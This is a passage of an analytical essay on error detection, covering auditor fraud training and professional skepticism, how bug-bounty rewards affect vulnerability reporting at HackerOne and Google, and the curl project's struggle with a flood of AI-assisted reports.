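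Lloyd Bierstaker, Hunton and Thibodeau (2012), in *Does Fraud Training Help Auditors Identify Fraud Risk Factors?*, tested a 30-minute session on fraud risk. They gave 369 experienced auditors a complex simulated audit containing 15 planted warning signs of fraud. During a 64-hour training programme, 143 of the auditors had attended the fraud session, while the other 226 had spent the same half hour learning about general internal control risk, the risk that a company's own procedures will fail to prevent or catch mistakes. Those with the fraud training identified significantly more of the warning signs and knew more about fraud risk, and the researchers called even this modest exposure "quite effective".

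The record of the second author, James Hunton, is a serious reason not to rely on this result. Hunton was an accounting professor at Bentley University. In 2014, a university investigation concluded that he had fabricated the data in two papers and might have destroyed evidence, according to Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015). The university's ethics officer wrote that all the research he had done while on its faculty "must now be considered suspect". The fraud-training study came out in May 2012, seven months before he resigned. Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn research, later counted 37 retractions of his work.

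The problem extends to other work on how auditors detect fraud. Bentley University investigated Hunton's study of brainstorming about fraud and contacted the accounting firms that might have taken part. None could find evidence that they had worked with him or supplied the data, according to Accounting Today's *American Accounting Association Retracts Articles By Professor Accused of Misconduct*. The American Accounting Association then retracted 25 articles and part of another based on the university's findings. Meckfessel and Moehrle (2017), in *Self-regulation of the academic accounting literature*, list the retracted papers and warn of a knock-on effect on studies that relied on them.

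The study needs an independent replication before anyone treats it as evidence that half an hour of fraud training works. The investigators' verdict on Hunton's research as a whole does not prove that this study's data are false, and there is no finding of misconduct against his two co-authors here.

Even if the data are genuine, the contrast with the *BMJ* trial may be smaller than the two studies' descriptions suggest. With groups of 143 and 226, a simple comparison would be statistically significant at a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The *BMJ*'s training produced a gain of one error on the second paper. *Keep calm and carry on* gives the standard deviation on the first paper as 1.9 errors, so the gain was roughly half a standard deviation. This "slight" effect could be larger than that of the method Lloyd Bierstaker and colleagues called quite effective.

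The fraud study also shares the *BMJ* trial's weakness on false alarms. Half an hour of hearing about fraud could plausibly make people more suspicious of everything in the file. They would then identify more of the 15 planted signs even if they had not learned to tell a warning sign from an innocent oddity.

### Why a narrow lesson might work better

If short, specific lessons do work better than general courses, the most obvious reason is that they match the test more closely. An auditor who has just heard a list of warning signs needs only to recognise them in the file, whereas a reviewer who has learned the principles of a fair trial has to work out that a particular sentence breaks one of them. The match was closest for the researchers who used COBPeer, the compulsory checklist form, because their training module covered the items on the form.

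Training that closely matches the test looks good in a trial but may be less useful elsewhere. If a test contains only the kinds of error that the lesson covered, a high score shows that people remember the lesson but gives little evidence of whether they would recognise a flaw nobody had described to them. The match in the *BMJ* trial was closer than the phrase "general course" suggests, because reviewers learned how to appraise randomized trials and every test paper reported one.

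*Fraud Risk Assessment* summarises two 2018 experiments by Bierstaker, Hanes-Downey, Rose and Thibodeau, without Hunton, that compared a traditional checklist with a one-page story of a real fraud, taken from a case brought by the American financial regulator. The story led to better assessments of fraud risk than the checklist. The proposed explanation is that a story helps novices organise what they know in the way experts do. It shows how warning signs that a checklist presents separately arise from the same scheme, which may help an auditor recognise a combination that no list includes. One of the four largest accounting firms took part in the research and has since changed its fraud training.

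Fraud training does not necessarily help people recognise the risk of fraud. Strand and Lancaster (2001), in *An experimental assessment of business students' performance*, asked students to judge how vulnerable an organisation was to theft by its employees. Students who had received fraud training from an employer were no better than others at recognising an increased risk. Those who knew more accounting, had read about employee theft or had come across it at work were more likely to recognise an increased risk. However, the study did not assign these experiences at random, and a person who has seen a colleague steal may simply have become quicker to suspect theft.

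The delay between the lesson and the test could also matter. The *BMJ*'s reviewers waited two to three months for their first test, whereas the auditors seem to have taken theirs in the same programme as the lesson. A test given months later measures what people remember as well as what they understood. No trial described here varied the delay while keeping the lesson and the test the same, so its effect is unknown. If it is large, a journal would do better to send a short lesson with each manuscript than to hold a workshop once a year.

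Feedback may be the most neglected of the three. Reviewers rarely find out which errors they missed, and the feedback that journals have tested did not tell them. In the *Annals* trials, the feedback was a copy of the editor's rating. A reviewer who gets 3 out of 5 learns that the review was mediocre but not that the randomization was biased. Mentors could have pointed out missed errors. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* describes a trial that offered each new reviewer a named mentor, because its authors suspected that earlier training had lacked focus and detail. But the trial only encouraged reviewers to phone or email their mentors, and a mentor can't point out an error that he or she has also missed.

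Planted errors avoid this difficulty because the teacher knows where they are. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* proposes calibrating reviewers on test manuscripts, which would show how accurately they identify problems with methods and analysis. A journal could go further and show reviewers which errors they missed and which sound passages they wrongly criticised. Showing them their wrong criticisms matters because feedback on missed errors alone would teach them to object more often.

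## Making auditors more skeptical

An auditor who knows the warning signs of fraud can still explain them away. Suppose a manufacturer's sales have grown by 7% while its workforce and factory space have both shrunk by about a fifth. The auditor may notice the mismatch but accept the finance director's explanation. To prevent this, auditing standards require professional skepticism, which the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, defines as an attitude that includes a questioning mind and a critical assessment of the evidence.

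The two parts of that definition could have different effects. A questioning mind may only lower auditors' criterion, so that they catch more misstatements (wrong figures in the accounts) but also spend more time on figures that turn out to be right. A critical assessment of the evidence should improve discrimination, because auditors who weigh evidence carefully will also drop suspicions it doesn't support.

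### Traits, judgments and actions

Much of the research uses a model that Mark Nelson published in 2009. In this model, an auditor's knowledge, personal traits and incentives affect how he or she interprets evidence. The result is a skeptical judgment, such as a higher estimate of the risk of fraud. That judgment may lead to a skeptical action, such as an extra test or a question to the client's managers. An auditor has to act on a concern to uncover a misstatement, but acting takes time and can annoy the client.

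Researchers measure the trait with a questionnaire that Kathy Hurtt published in 2010. Respondents rate how far they agree with 30 statements about themselves, which cover six characteristics: a questioning mind, willingness to suspend judgment, a desire for knowledge, an interest in other people's motives, self-esteem and autonomy. Hurtt included the last two because an auditor needs some confidence to act on a doubt.

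It isn't clear how well such traits predict what auditors do. A review of research from 2013 to 2015, published by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), describes a study by Hurtt and colleagues in which auditors with higher trait skepticism detected more inconsistencies in audit documents. It also describes a study by Quadackers and colleagues in which auditors who tended to presume that clients might be dishonest made more skeptical judgments. That result is unsurprising, and it doesn't show that their judgments were more accurate.

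### Scores, prompts and the partner's tone

After the PCAOB complained that auditors lacked skepticism, some international firms began giving junior staff their scores on Hurtt's questionnaire and urging the low scorers to be more skeptical. In *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms’ Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*, Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey tested the effects of the scores and the urging separately. Auditors ask a client's customers to confirm how much they owe, and a reply that disagrees with the client's books is called a confirmation exception. It may mean that the client invented a sale, or only that a payment is still in the post. Participants filled in the questionnaire and, a week later, examined two simulated exceptions.

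Compared with a control group, people who were both told their scores and prompted to be more skeptical took more skeptical actions and made more accurate judgments. Telling people their scores increased only the number of actions, while the prompt improved only the accuracy of their judgments.

The scores seem to have lowered people's threshold for doing extra work, since they did more of it but were no better at judging which exceptions deserved it. They may also have been reacting to a meaningless number, because the questionnaire did not predict how skeptically people behaved in the experiment.

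The effect of the prompt looks more like better discrimination, but the evidence for this is weaker, because overall accuracy can also rise when reluctant checkers merely become more willing to object. Participants took no extra actions, which counts against that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because they could have become more suspicious of both exceptions without testing more. With only two exceptions per person, researchers could estimate discrimination (d′) only for whole groups. Better judgment would affect the accounts only if the prompt also changed where people directed their tests. Aiming the same number of tests at the right exceptions would catch more misstatements.

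Encouragement can also come from the partner, the senior auditor who leads the audit. In *Professional Skepticism*, Carpenter and Reimers (2013) varied how strongly the partner emphasised skepticism and how many signs of fraud the case contained. According to IFAC, audit managers identified fraud risk factors and chose relevant tests more effectively and efficiently when the partner's emphasis was strong. The gain in efficiency suggests that managers may have become better at telling relevant items from irrelevant ones, rather than simply listing more of everything, but it is not a direct measure of false alarms.

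The partner's tone may matter most to people who are not naturally skeptical. *The Role of "Tone at The Top" and Knowledge of Fraud* describes an experiment in which the partner's tone helped auditors with a weak skeptical attitude the most.

Auditors also become less skeptical when they expect little fraud. In an experiment described in *Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism*, Payne and Ramsay (2005) led some auditors to expect a low risk of fraud. These auditors trusted the client more than auditors who had no risk assessment, while those led to expect a moderate or high risk trusted the client less. These effects look like changes in criterion, although Payne and Ramsay measured only how truthful auditors thought the client was, not whether they were right. Most audits begin with a risk assessment, so a firm that urges skepticism may undo that message whenever it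 classes a client as low risk.

### A cue for experienced auditors

The best data on false alarms come from an experiment by Hobson, Mayew and colleagues at the University of Illinois and Duke University, *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* (2017). They recruited 31 current and retired auditors with an average of 24 years' experience. Each judged four companies from their financial statements and about seven minutes of an earnings call, in which the chief executive answers analysts' questions about the latest results. The companies came from a pool of ten, five of which had later restated their accounts in connection with fraud, a regulator's investigation or a class-action lawsuit. The auditors knew that half the pool was fraudulent.

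Half the auditors read that cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when saying something they know is untrue, can help reveal deception. The researchers did not explain how to recognise this discomfort in someone's speech. The auditors then judged whether each company was committing fraud and marked the passages that worried them, which the researchers compared with the subject of the actual fraud. The reported rates give these values of d′ and c:

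| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole companies, no cue | 43% | 17% | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Whole companies, with the cue | 70% | 28% | 1.11 | 0.03 |
| Sentences in fraud companies' calls, no cue | 21% | 16% | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Sentences in fraud companies' calls, with the cue | 32% | 15% | 0.57 | 0.74 |

Auditors caught many more of the fraudulent companies with the cue. Hobson and colleagues stress that the rise in false alarms was not statistically significant. But each company-level rate is based on only about 30 judgments, and the rise in d′ in the same data could easily be due to chance. The fall in c is harder to attribute to chance. Auditors judged 31% of companies fraudulent without the cue and 50% with it. If the uncued auditors had only lowered their criterion until their false-alarm rate matched that of the cued auditors, they would have caught about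 58% of the fraudulent companies, so a lower criterion could explain roughly half of the improvement.

The results for sentences are better evidence of discrimination, because auditors with the cue marked more of the sentences that concerned the fraud and no more of the others. They also wrote longer notes about fraudulent companies but not about honest ones. However, all the sentences came from five companies' calls, and a researcher had to decide which sentences concerned the fraud.

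The choice of companies also made it easier to spot fraud by listening for discomfort than it would have been with an ordinary set of calls. Hobson and colleagues had measured signs of dissonance in the executives' voices in earlier research. They chose eight of the ten companies because the fraudulent ones scored high and the honest ones low, then added two that went against the pattern.

Hobson and colleagues argue that auditors learn over the years to avoid accusing honest clients, because acting on a suspicion brings few rewards and many problems, such as budget overruns and tension with the client. The cue helped by making warning signs harder to explain away. In *Experienced auditors better at fraud detection after a simple cue* (2017), Mark Peecher, one of the researchers, describes new auditors as seeing fraud where there is none and then learning not to "cry wolf".

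A separate experiment with accounting students supports this explanation. The students caught 50% of the fraudulent companies without the cue and 47% with it. The cue seems to have prompted experienced auditors to use knowledge they had been reluctant to use. If it had taught people something new about lying, it should have helped the students too.

Fraud is much rarer in ordinary audits, so the extra false alarms would matter more. If 20 companies in 1,000 were fraudulent, then at the rates in the table, the cue would lead auditors to catch about five more of them and raise more than 100 extra false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much it costs to investigate an honest company and who bears the cost.

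### Inquiries that find nothing

The auditor who raised the doubt usually bears that cost. Joseph Brazel, an accounting professor who has studied the problem with colleagues, uses the term "costly skepticism" for an inquiry that was reasonable given the evidence but took extra time and found no misstatement. In signal detection terms, such an inquiry is a false alarm, but a good auditor should sometimes raise false alarms of this kind.

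Such inquiries are common because most figures are right. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, a working paper by Brazel and two colleagues, cites a study of 160 samples that auditors tested in 51 audits. Nearly 60% of the samples contained no misstatement. Of the auditors in the paper's own experiment, 26% had never detected a material misstatement, one large enough to matter to investors.

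*The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues, 2019) tested whether supervisors' ratings of a skeptical auditor depend on what the auditor finds. In the study, 89 audit seniors, who supervise junior staff, rated a fictional junior named Sam. Sam had noticed that a division's sales were growing while its workforce and factory space shrank, and had gone over budget investigating. The evidence and Sam's reaction to it were the same for everyone, but half the seniors read that the investigation uncovered a significant misstatement and the others read that it found nothing.

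Sam scored 3.26 for finding a misstatement and 1.65 for finding nothing, on a scale from −5 to +5 where 0 meant "met expectations". The gap is nearly one standard deviation. An earlier experiment with 96 seniors produced almost the same scores. A note in the budget file explaining why Sam had investigated did not change the ratings. In the earlier experiment, consulting the supervisor beforehand did not remove the gap either.

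Brazel and colleagues call this a penalty, but even when Sam found nothing, the average rating was above "met expectations". Nobody rated a junior who had seen the same mismatch and ignored it, so the experiment can't show whether Sam would have done better by keeping quiet. Marshall, Mullis and colleagues ran two experiments to separate the effects of inquiring, going over budget and finding a misstatement. They concluded that supervisors reward auditors who find a misstatement but do not penalise those who find nothing, even if those auditors go over budget.

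Missing out on a bonus can still discourage people. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* explains that audit firms rank staff against others with the same experience and use the rankings to decide pay and promotion. Juniors who find nothing can therefore fall behind luckier colleagues without receiving a bad rating. The paper also reports that juniors expect supervisors to react badly to fruitless inquiries. That expectation could deter them from inquiring even if Marshall and colleagues are right about how supervisors behave.

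### When rewards backfire

The obvious remedy is to reward auditors for reasonable inquiries, whatever the result. North Carolina State University's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) describes three experiments in which Brazel, Justin Leiby and Tammie Rech Schaefer tried this.

The first involved 112 audit seniors, 110 of whom the researchers could include in the analysis. The seniors read that they had already questioned some of a client's figures, exceeded the budget, annoyed the client and found nothing. For half of them, the manager had rated this work "exceeded expectations", which served as the reward. The others received "met expectations". All the seniors then reviewed a division whose sales had risen by 9% while measures such as its number of customers and employees had fallen by 1%, 21% or 41%. The working paper, which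 reports this first experiment, gives the share who decided that the sales figures needed further work:

| Fall in customers, employees and similar measures | 1% (minor red flag) | 21% (moderate) | 41% (severe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 35% | 50% | 70% |
| Reward | 45% | 53% | 44% |

NC State reports that auditors who had received the reward were less likely to act on red flags. The overall difference was small (47% asked for more work, compared with 53% of the others) and came entirely from the severe red flags. If severe red flags deserved an inquiry and minor ones did not, d′ was about 0.9 without the reward and zero with it. The reward mainly stopped auditors from matching their actions to the evidence, rather than making them more cautious in general.

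The reward doesn't seem to have impaired the seniors' judgment, since both groups saw the mismatch as larger when the red flag was more severe. But seniors who saw a larger mismatch were more likely to ask for further work only in the group without the reward. When the red flag was severe, 79% of the seniors without the reward planned to mention it to their manager, compared with 53% of those with the reward.

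Each percentage in the table comes from only 16 to 20 people, so these figures need caution. For severe red flags, the gap between 70% and 44% amounts to about five auditors, and chance alone could produce it. The researchers rely more on a statistical analysis of why the reward might have reduced skepticism. Auditors who received it thought that such ratings would place them higher among their peers, and those who expected a higher ranking were less likely to investigate. Brazel's explanation is that the auditors felt lucky and decided to "quit while they were ahead". But expecting a high ranking after an excellent rating is almost the same as receiving the rating, so the analysis is weak evidence of what they were thinking.

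The second experiment repeated the test with 36 professional auditors and 52 graduate students in accounting. The professionals reacted as before, but students who received the reward became more likely to follow up on red flags. NC State quotes Brazel as concluding that auditors learn their reaction at work, where a reward for finding nothing comes as a surprise. This is plausible, but students also differ from auditors in other ways, such as how much they know about the consequences of going over budget.

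In the third experiment, half of 71 accounting students also learned that their supervisor consistently supported costly skepticism. This produced a larger increase in identifying and investigating red flags. However, a single reward had already worked on students in the second experiment, and the third did not test whether consistent support would change the behaviour of experienced auditors, for whom the reward had backfired.

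The evidence on working auditors is less direct. In the first experiment, seniors who said their own managers would reward an inquiry that found nothing felt more motivated to be skeptical, but the reward still had a negative effect. In a survey in the same working paper, 127 audit supervisors rated a junior who had investigated and found nothing, and those who thought their own partner would approve gave higher ratings. A later survey, which NC State also describes, found the same pattern. Supervisors may therefore need encouragement from their own superiors before they can encourage others to be skeptical.

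None of the three experiments used known misstatements to measure false alarms. A severe red flag is a good reason to investigate, but the figures behind it may be correct. The results therefore show whether auditors responded to the evidence, not whether they caught more errors.

### Whether skepticism can be trained

The case for training rests mostly on studies of a single prompt or cue. Saiewitz and colleagues tested people a week after they filled in the questionnaire, and Hobson and colleagues gave auditors the cue as they began their judgments. A change within minutes or days may only mean that people have understood what the researcher wants. Before calling it training, we would want to see auditors behave differently months later, on ordinary audits, without a recent reminder. IFAC's review found few studies on the role of training in developing skepticism.

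Studies disagree about whether auditors become more skeptical with experience. In Payne and Ramsay's experiment, junior staff were more skeptical than seniors, which suggests that what auditors learn at the start wears off. A study by Sargent in IFAC's review found that skepticism generally rose with experience, although auditors with low or average trait skepticism became less skeptical for a few years in mid-career. Both studies compared different people at different career stages, so they can't show how any individual changed, and the auditors who stay may differ from those who leave.

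Skepticism is also hard to train because auditors define it in different ways. *Professional Skepticism: Practitioners’ Perceptions and Training Practices* reports that most of 66 auditors considered its definition subjective. One auditor might conclude from a course on skepticism that they should trust clients less, and another that they should document more.

In an experiment by Lee and Welker, cited by Hobson and colleagues, senior accountants were bad at telling when someone in a simulated audit interview was lying, and training them to detect lies did not help. Giving auditors relevant knowledge may work better. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes an experiment in which auditors used data tests that someone else had built. Explaining how the tests had been developed made these auditors more skeptical, though not as skeptical as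 people who had developed the tests themselves. This fits Nelson's model, in which skepticism depends on knowledge as well as attitude.

The penalties for fruitless inquiries could undo the benefits of even a good course. An auditor who learns to follow up on mismatches will usually find an innocent explanation, go over budget and get lower ratings than colleagues. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* points out that firms' training cases make this worse because they involve misstatements, so trainees learn to expect inquiries to find something. If firms added cases in which a reasonable inquiry finds nothing, auditors would be prepared for the usual result and supervisors could practice rewarding the inquiry anyway. These cases would also let firms measure false alarms, and so learn whether a course had improved auditors' judgment or only made them more suspicious.

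## Paying outsiders for each error found

Bug bounties are payments to outsiders for each valid fault they report. Most are for vulnerabilities, which are faults in software that an attacker could exploit. Whoever offers the bounty has to deal with the reports that turn out to be wrong, whereas an auditor who raises a doubt usually suffers the consequences if it comes to nothing. Google, Microsoft and Apple run their own programmes, while many smaller companies use a platform such as HackerOne, which manages bounties for its clients and had handled more than $100 million in payments by May 2020.

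### From scope to payment

A company starts by publishing the scope of its programme, which tells hunters what they may test and how to submit a report without risking a lawsuit. That assurance can lead hunters to report more errors even before the company pays anyone. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) cites a survey of 1,698 of HackerOne's top hunters, in which nearly 25% had not reported a vulnerability they had found because the company had no such policy and they feared legal trouble.

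The hunter then searches for vulnerabilities. Finding some takes almost no effort with an automated scanner, but finding others takes hours of mapping a company's network and working out who has access to what. A hunter who finds something writes a report, and the company's staff triage it by checking whether the problem is real, whether somebody has already reported it and how much harm it could do. At Google, one report can reveal several bugs, but most reports reveal none.

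The company pays only the first person to report a vulnerability. Until the company fixes it, which took a median of 52 days in HackerOne's data, other hunters who find it earn nothing. The payment usually depends on the type of vulnerability and the product it affects. Google currently offers up to $101,010 for a way to run one's own code on its most sensitive systems, and its reviewers adjust the amount for things like the quality of the report.

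A hunter who cares only about money should search when

p × R > C

where p is the chance of ending up with a valid report that nobody else has already filed, R is the reward and C is the cost of the effort. The median bounty in HackerOne's data was about $367. A hunter with a one-in-ten chance of earning it can expect about $37, which might justify an hour's work but not a week's. Many hunters also want experience, a reputation or a job, so R is often worth more to them than the cash.

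Once the search is over, the only remaining cost is writing the report. If that takes $20 worth of time, a $367 bounty makes it worth filing any report with more than about a 5% chance of being valid. If an AI system can write the report for $1, the threshold falls to about 0.3%.

Bounties therefore encourage hunters to lower their criterion for reporting an error, because they gain from a hit and lose very little from a false alarm. This can still work well if triage is cheap and accurate, since the company's staff can apply a higher criterion to the reports, much as radiologists re-examine the suspicious images from a first pass. This second review adds to the cost of the bounty program.

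### What a larger reward buys

A larger reward can attract more searchers, and it can lead each one to spend longer searching or to look for vulnerabilities that are harder to find. Economists measure the combined response as an elasticity, the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in the reward. With a constant elasticity of 0.2, doubling the reward brings in about 15% more reports (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). The company would have to raise the reward 32-fold to double the number of reports.

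Extra reports are also expensive, because the company pays the higher reward for every report, including those it would have received anyway. If raising the reward from $1,000 to $2,000 increases the number of reports from 100 to 115, the total bill rises from $100,000 to $230,000, or about $8,700 for each extra report.

Sridhar and Ng estimated that a 10% higher bounty brings the median programme on HackerOne 1% to 2% more valid reports, an elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2. They modelled the number of valid reports each programme received in a month, using data from August 2014 to January 2020 that covered more than 50,000 such reports. In their two main models that allow for reverse causation, the coefficients on the logarithm of the bounty are 0.79 and 0.68. The median programme received four valid reports a month, so doubling its bounty would bring in about half a report more a month.

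Sridhar and Ng worried about reverse causation in two other variables, the time a company takes to fix vulnerabilities and the number of new programmes. A company that gets many reports will take longer to fix each one, which could make slow fixing look like a cause of more reports. Good results might also persuade new companies to join the platform. To address this, they used instruments, which are variables that affect the outcome only through the suspected cause. For the number of new programmes, they used the number of data breaches made public in the previous nine months, since news of breaches could push companies to sign up. For the time to fix vulnerabilities, they used the same company's figure from three months earlier.

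Sridhar and Ng had no instrumental variable for the bounty, so their elasticity estimate is less reliable than their method would lead one to expect. Companies pay more for severe vulnerabilities, which are often harder to find, so months with high average payments may also have few reports. Companies may also raise their bounties once hunters have found the easy vulnerabilities. Either pattern would make hunters look less responsive to money than they are, and Sridhar and Ng think their estimate is probably too low. Ng worked at HackerOne, which has a commercial interest in showing that companies with small budgets can benefit from bounties.

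Programmes also received fewer valid reports as they aged. In a model that compares each programme with itself over time, those at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer a month than those at the 25th, a large drop given that the median was four. In the main models that compare different programmes, the effect was about a sixth as large and could have been due to chance. Comparing each programme with itself is better, because companies that joined HackerOne early probably differ from those that joined later. But it does not account for changes in scope, and a company that lets hunters test more of its software gives them new vulnerabilities to find.

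### Google's reward increase

A single large change in rewards is easier to study than differences between companies. Google barely changed its rewards between 2013 and July 2024, when it raised the top reward in its main programme from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for its least sensitive products stayed the same. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), Wang, Banchio and colleagues counted 957 distinct, valid vulnerabilities, reported by 487 people in the 18 months before the increase and the six months after it.

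Hunters found an average of 12.9 more vulnerabilities a month after the increase (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 22.0). The totals imply a rise from about 37 a month to about 50. Wang and colleagues divided the percentage rise in vulnerabilities by the percentage rise in the average reward Google actually paid, which gave an elasticity of 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45), close to the HackerOne estimate. For the most valuable vulnerabilities the response looks much stronger, although this depends on how one defines "valuable":

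| | Found per month before | Found per month after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the most sensitive products (Tier 0) | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| In reports of exceptional quality | 1.50 | 5.66 | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |

For vulnerabilities that reviewers rated high or critical in severity, the elasticity was 0.26 (0.08 to 0.65), barely higher than for vulnerabilities overall.

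The Tier 0 result is based on about six vulnerabilities in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after it. For changes this large, the elasticity also depends on the formula. The constant-elasticity formula that gave 15% for a doubling gives an elasticity of about 2.9 here, instead of 7.24. Google also redrew the product categories in its reward table that month, so relabelling could account for part of the jump. But reports of exceptional quality also became much more common, and it makes sense that hunters would respond most where the reward rose most.

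The increase in the total is less certain. In October 2024, Google launched a separate programme for its cloud products, with similar rewards and its own publicity. When Wang and colleagues removed cloud vulnerabilities, which had made up roughly 40% of the programme's total before the split, the overall increase disappeared, but the increase in Tier 0 vulnerabilities and high-quality reports remained. A large grant also drew some of the best hunters away from the main programme in December, which could have hidden a real increase in non-cloud vulnerabilities.

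Two other Google programmes, whose posted rewards did not change, received 11% more vulnerabilities over the same period, a rise that could easily be due to chance. But their average reward per vulnerability rose by 76%. Average payments can evidently change a lot with the mix of vulnerabilities hunters find, so they are an imperfect measure of the incentive Google offered.

Wang and colleagues also helped separate the two effects of money by comparing the finds of newcomers with those of veterans, meaning anyone who had submitted a report before the increase. Veterans found fewer vulnerabilities overall than before, though the drop was no bigger than usual for people who had been in the programme a while. But they found more Tier 0 vulnerabilities and wrote more reports of exceptional quality, which suggests that they redirected their effort towards the bigger rewards.

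Newcomers accounted for the growth in the total, and they also found more of the valuable vulnerabilities. The number of people submitting a first report each month hardly changed, so the increase came from a small group of newcomers who each found several vulnerabilities in their first six months. They may have been more skilled than earlier newcomers, or the higher rewards may have persuaded them to work harder. Some may have switched from other companies' programmes, in which case those companies lost some of the reports that Google gained.

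Wang and colleagues suggest that most hunters report vulnerabilities they come across while using Google's products for other reasons. These hunters need to be paid enough to make writing a report worthwhile, but paying them more does not lead them to find more. A minority treat hunting as a major source of income and choose the programmes that pay best. HackerOne's programme managers also told Sridhar and Ng that the best hunters care most about the size of a bounty and beginners care least. A company that wants to find its worst vulnerabilities would therefore do better to raise its top rewards than to pay more for everything.

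### Why more finds may not mean a higher hit rate

Suppose a company's software contains 200 vulnerabilities and hunters report 40 of them, or 20%. The next year the company releases a lot of new code, the number of vulnerabilities rises to 400, and hunters report 50. They have reported a quarter more vulnerabilities than the year before, but only 12.5% of the total. Wang and colleagues could not get data on how many vulnerabilities Google's systems contained, so they can't rule out that some of the increase happened because there were more to find.

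A fall in reports is hard to interpret for the same reason. Hunters may send an old programme fewer reports because few vulnerabilities remain, which would be a success, or because the rewards are too small to justify looking for the harder ones. Sridhar and Ng also estimated that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies outside the industries they studied separately, although they treat this figure as uncertain. Financial companies may have better security, or hunters may be selling the vulnerabilities they find to criminals, who can easily make money from stolen bank details.

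A company could estimate what share of vulnerabilities bounty hunters report at different rewards by planting some in a test copy of its software, as researchers have planted errors in manuscripts. However, hunters might search a test copy differently from a live product.

Both studies left out invalid reports, so they show that paying outsiders can bring in more valid reports but not how many false alarms came with them. Neither study shows how many of the vulnerabilities a company's own engineers would have found anyway.

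### Who pays for the false alarms

Companies have long known that opening a programme to everyone brings in many invalid reports. Sridhar and Ng report that public programmes on HackerOne attracted 3.5 times as many hunters as private, invitation-only ones, but about ten times as many invalid reports, or nearly three times as many per hunter. When HackerOne last published figures, 79% of its programmes were private.

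The usual cost estimates leave out the staff time needed to sift through reports. One analysis that Sridhar and Ng cite put the average cost of a public bug bounty programme at $85,000 a year and its yield at 156 distinct vulnerabilities, or about $545 each. That figure excludes platform fees as well as staff time.

For a small team, sorting real reports from false ones can be the main burden of a bounty. The curl project maintains a free tool for transferring data over the internet, which runs on perhaps 30 billion devices. It launched a bounty through HackerOne in April 2019 and closed it on January 31, 2026. By then, people were using AI systems to write reports about vulnerabilities that did not exist. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, called the closure "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting" in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). In a notice quoted in TechRadar's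 *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

Each of these reports took work to dismiss. According to CoClaw, a website that has chronicled the episode, Stenberg estimated in July 2025 that a report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for 30 minutes to three hours. If each of them spent that long, one report took 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total, whether or not it was valid.

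Stenberg had first tried to deter people from raising false alarms. According to LWN, a news site covering Linux and free software, he asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. Ending the bounty instead removed the reward for a lucky guess.

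The bad reports did then disappear, but probably more because AI tools had improved than because the bounty had ended. The project went back to taking reports through HackerOne, without paying for them, and volume doubled again. About 15% or 16% of the reports were real vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, which summarizes one of Stenberg's posts. Nearly all the reports showed signs of AI assistance. Maintainers of dozens of other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Django, reported the same trend in a poll Stenberg ran. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has long paid bounties, so the improvement was not limited to projects that had stopped paying.

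By May 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg 2026, *The pressure*). On one Thursday that month, 18 arrived within 24 hours, which Stenberg compared to two months' worth of reports two years earlier (weekly email, May 18, 2026). Curl was offering no cash, so either many hunters were working for something other than money from curl, or AI had made searching so easy that very little reward was enough. In the hunter's condition, C had fallen far more than R. The HackerOne and Google studies used data from before these tools became widespread, so their elasticities may no longer hold.

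Better reports did not reduce the work. Someone on the team still had to verify each claim, judge its severity, write a patch, work out when the error had entered the code and publish an advisory. If triage took as long as it had in 2025 and 15% or 16% of reports were confirmed, the team would spend between 10 and 80 hours sorting reports for every real vulnerability before starting to fix it. Stenberg spent almost all his working days on the queue, and his wife voiced concern about his hours for the first time. Stenberg eventually announced in *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026* that the project would not accept any vulnerability reports between July 1 and August 3. During those weeks, the team would not act on even a perfectly written report of a serious vulnerability.

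The false alarms had also changed in character. In November, the AI developer Anthropic sent curl the results of an automated scan that claimed to have found 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no security risk | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong, with a fix that would have created the vulnerability it warned about | 1 |

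Of the scan's 45 reports, 41 identified something worth fixing, but the curl team classed only five of those as vulnerabilities. The scan was good at telling faulty code from sound code but much worse at telling dangerous faults from harmless ones, which Stenberg says human reporters also struggle to do. The verdicts also depend on the team's criterion. After receiving so many reports of problems that would almost never occur in practice, the team had begun to demand more before calling something a low-severity vulnerability. A stricter standard lowers the share of reports the team confirms, even if reporters are no less accurate.

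The same scanner had also found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's device in rare conditions. Stenberg argues that the project can't ignore AI-written reports, because some describe real vulnerabilities and ignoring those would leave users exposed. Since October 26, curl has instead asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, where volunteers can share the work of assessing them.

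### Bounties for errors in published research

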